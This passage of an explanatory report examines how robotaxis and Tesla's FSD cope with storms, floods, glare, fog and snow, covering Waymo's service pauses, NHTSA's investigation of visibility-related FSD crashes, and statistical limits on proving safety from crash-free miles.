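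ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo announced its next pause before the storm arrived, saying on Sunday 22 November that it would stop service at 4 a.m. the next day. Forecasters expected heavy rain together with king tides, the highest tides of the year, and city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Waymo described its decision as proactive, while St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026) reports that the mayor said the company had agreed to pause. It isn't clear how much of the decision came from Waymo's own weather limits and how much from the city's request.

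Pausing early gives cars time to finish their trips and leave the streets before flooding starts. It also means some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. An unnecessary pause causes fairly little disruption when the city is already asking people to stay at home, but it would cause much more on an ordinary working day.

A late stop can make traffic worse. The clearest example comes from a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, not from bad weather. Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and several Waymo cars stopped mid-trip in streets across the city with their hazard lights flashing, disrupting traffic (Fortune, 2025). Waymo (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. The reports don't show how much each cause added to the delay.

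Robotaxis in one fleet are likely to stop together because they run the same software. If 1,000 cars each had an independent 1% chance of getting stuck each hour, about 10 would get stuck per hour. If a storm instead gave the whole fleet a 1% chance each hour of getting stuck together, the average would still be 10, but in most hours no cars would get stuck, and occasionally all 1,000 would. A city can work round 10 stopped cars much more easily than 1,000. In April 2026, a malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

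### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced its degradation detection system at the same time. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the system has to warn them early enough to act.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the causes of the poor visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

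By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

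A warning just before a crash is nearly useless. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), a car travels 40 m if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then needs about 52 m to stop on dry asphalt. The driver therefore needs a warning at least 92 m before a stationary vehicle, about 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has stopped paying close attention may need much longer.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report until 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla later estimated that the update, if it had been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

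In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make false alarms less disruptive, but a silent yellow message is also easier to miss.

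The agency also asked how many training, validation and test examples with fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used for two versions of its system for detecting poor visibility. It asked for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for details of any changes Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Those answers could show whether the system had too few relevant examples or whether Tesla had set it to give fewer alarms. The letter does not contain Tesla's answers, which were due by 12 August.

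Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not reproduce the document's contents, so the title is only weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla's website advertises that FSD "Drives for You" and notes in smaller print that it requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. When a post said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The company also wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla whether these statements were accurate and whether they implied more ability than the system has.

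In an April 2025 call with investors, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw readings from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture. That could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary processing removes. It could not restore detail where the sensor had reached its maximum reading, and it would do little to restore contrast that thick fog or dust removed before the light reached the camera. By March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

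Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven in those conditions with the system on. The count is also likely too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The crashes are therefore better evidence of how the system fails than of how often. They also don't cover all bad weather, because NHTSA's definition of poor visibility leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with.

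### Which failures more data could fix

The Waymo car detected the flood but took the wrong action. Tesla's system often failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired. Fixing these two failures requires different kinds of data and different changes to the cars.

Training on more pictures of flooded roads would probably not have been enough to keep the Waymo car out of the water, because its software had already detected a possible flood. The software also needed a better rule for acting on uncertain detections. The rule Taylor and colleagues used for these would work here too. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 2%.

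A cautious rule like this works only if the estimates are good. If the software gave every ordinary puddle a 5% chance of being too deep, the car would stop at all of them, and on a fast road another driver might hit it from behind. Training on many floods and puddles of known depth could help the software distinguish them better, so that the car would stop for most floods and drive through most puddles. More data would help Waymo make a cautious rule practical, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

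Training data that include water depth are also hard to collect. A company can't send cars into deep water on public roads, and recordings of careful drivers who turn around rarely include the depth. Engineers could measure the depth on closed courses or set it in a simulator. They would then need to check that the results hold on real streets, where the water may be muddy, moving or covered in leaves.

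The case for more training data is more direct for Tesla's alarm. Engineers could label recordings by how badly glare, fog or dust had affected the image, then train the alarm on them. Park and colleagues used a similar method to teach a network when to ignore an obscured camera. The recordings would also need to include many clear scenes, or the alarm might go off so often that drivers learn to ignore it.

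Better training could help FSD keep track of a vehicle ahead when part of its outline remains visible, but training can't recover a vehicle that has disappeared completely into saturated pixels or thick dust. The car then needs radar or another sensor, or it has to slow down before its view gets too short. It could also warn the driver to take over, but the driver may be looking into the same glare.

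Tesla has a large supply of recordings. In a public statement that NHTSA quoted, the company wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is about 206 million miles a day, and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That conclusion doesn't follow from the mileage, because a rare scenario improves the model only if Tesla finds the recording, labels it correctly and uses it in training. The company told NHTSA that labelling gaps had kept it from identifying every relevant crash.

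### What 50,000 miles without a crash would prove

Waymo's snow programme raises the question of how much driving is enough. The company has reported driving tens of thousands of miles in snow, but its October 2025 post gives neither an exact total nor the number of crashes. Suppose the total was 50,000 miles and there were no crashes.

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 3/n limit for hazards that have never appeared also applies to crashes, with n as the number of miles. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles.

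Human drivers do much better than that. Waymo's safety data through June 2026 include a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets in the areas where its cars operate. The upper limit from 50,000 snowy miles is about 16 times as high. The table shows how far a car would have to drive without a crash of each type to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human one:

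| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Chance of no crash in 50,000 miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 795,000 | 83% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 92% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 99% |

A system with five times the human rate of injury crashes would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below the human rate would take 795,000 miles with no injury crashes, or about 1.26 million miles with one.

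The human benchmark comes from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where snow is rare, so it doesn't measure driving in snow. It also excludes freeways. The rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. These figures include a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. A fair test in Denver would compare Waymo with people driving on the same streets in the same snow. If those drivers' injury-crash rate were twice the general benchmark, Waymo would need only about 400,000 crash-free miles to show that it did better.

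Several other problems make the 50,000 miles weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Waymo's test cars in Denver had people in the driver's seat, who may have prevented crashes that a driverless car would have had. The software also changes, so some of the miles may come from versions that Waymo no longer uses. And "snow" covers everything from a light dusting to a whiteout. If 2% of the miles were on ice, the test would include 1,000 icy miles, and the upper limit for ice would be about 3,000 crashes per million miles.

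One objection to this calculation is that it leaves out what else is known about the car. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its injury crash rate was 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark, and its serious crash rate was 95% below. A system that avoids other cars so well in dry weather is unlikely to be 16 times worse than people in light snow. Its dry-weather record is therefore useful evidence about skills that carry over to bad weather, but it is little evidence of whether the car can recognise black ice or choose a safe speed on it.

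The overall record also leaves out some of the worst weather, because Waymo pauses its service during it, while the human benchmark includes people who keep driving. This gap can't explain most of the difference. If storms made up 1% of human driving and doubled the crash rate, leaving them out would lower the average by only about 1%. But the record can also omit failures like the one in San Antonio, where an empty car ended up in a creek. Nobody was hurt, so it doesn't count as an injury crash.

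Engineers can learn faster from events that are more common than crashes, such as skids, hard braking and interventions by a safety driver. If safety drivers intervened once every 500 miles, 50,000 miles would include about 100 interventions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Engineers can use such rates to check whether a new version of the software is better than the last. The rates are less useful for estimating crash risk, because a car with few interventions can still crash on a rare patch of ice that nobody notices in time.

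A passenger service would collect miles faster. If 200 cars each drove 150 miles on every snowy day, they would cover 795,000 miles in about 27 snowy days and 14.3 million miles in about 480. Those 480 days would be spread over several winters, and Waymo would probably have changed the software many times by then.
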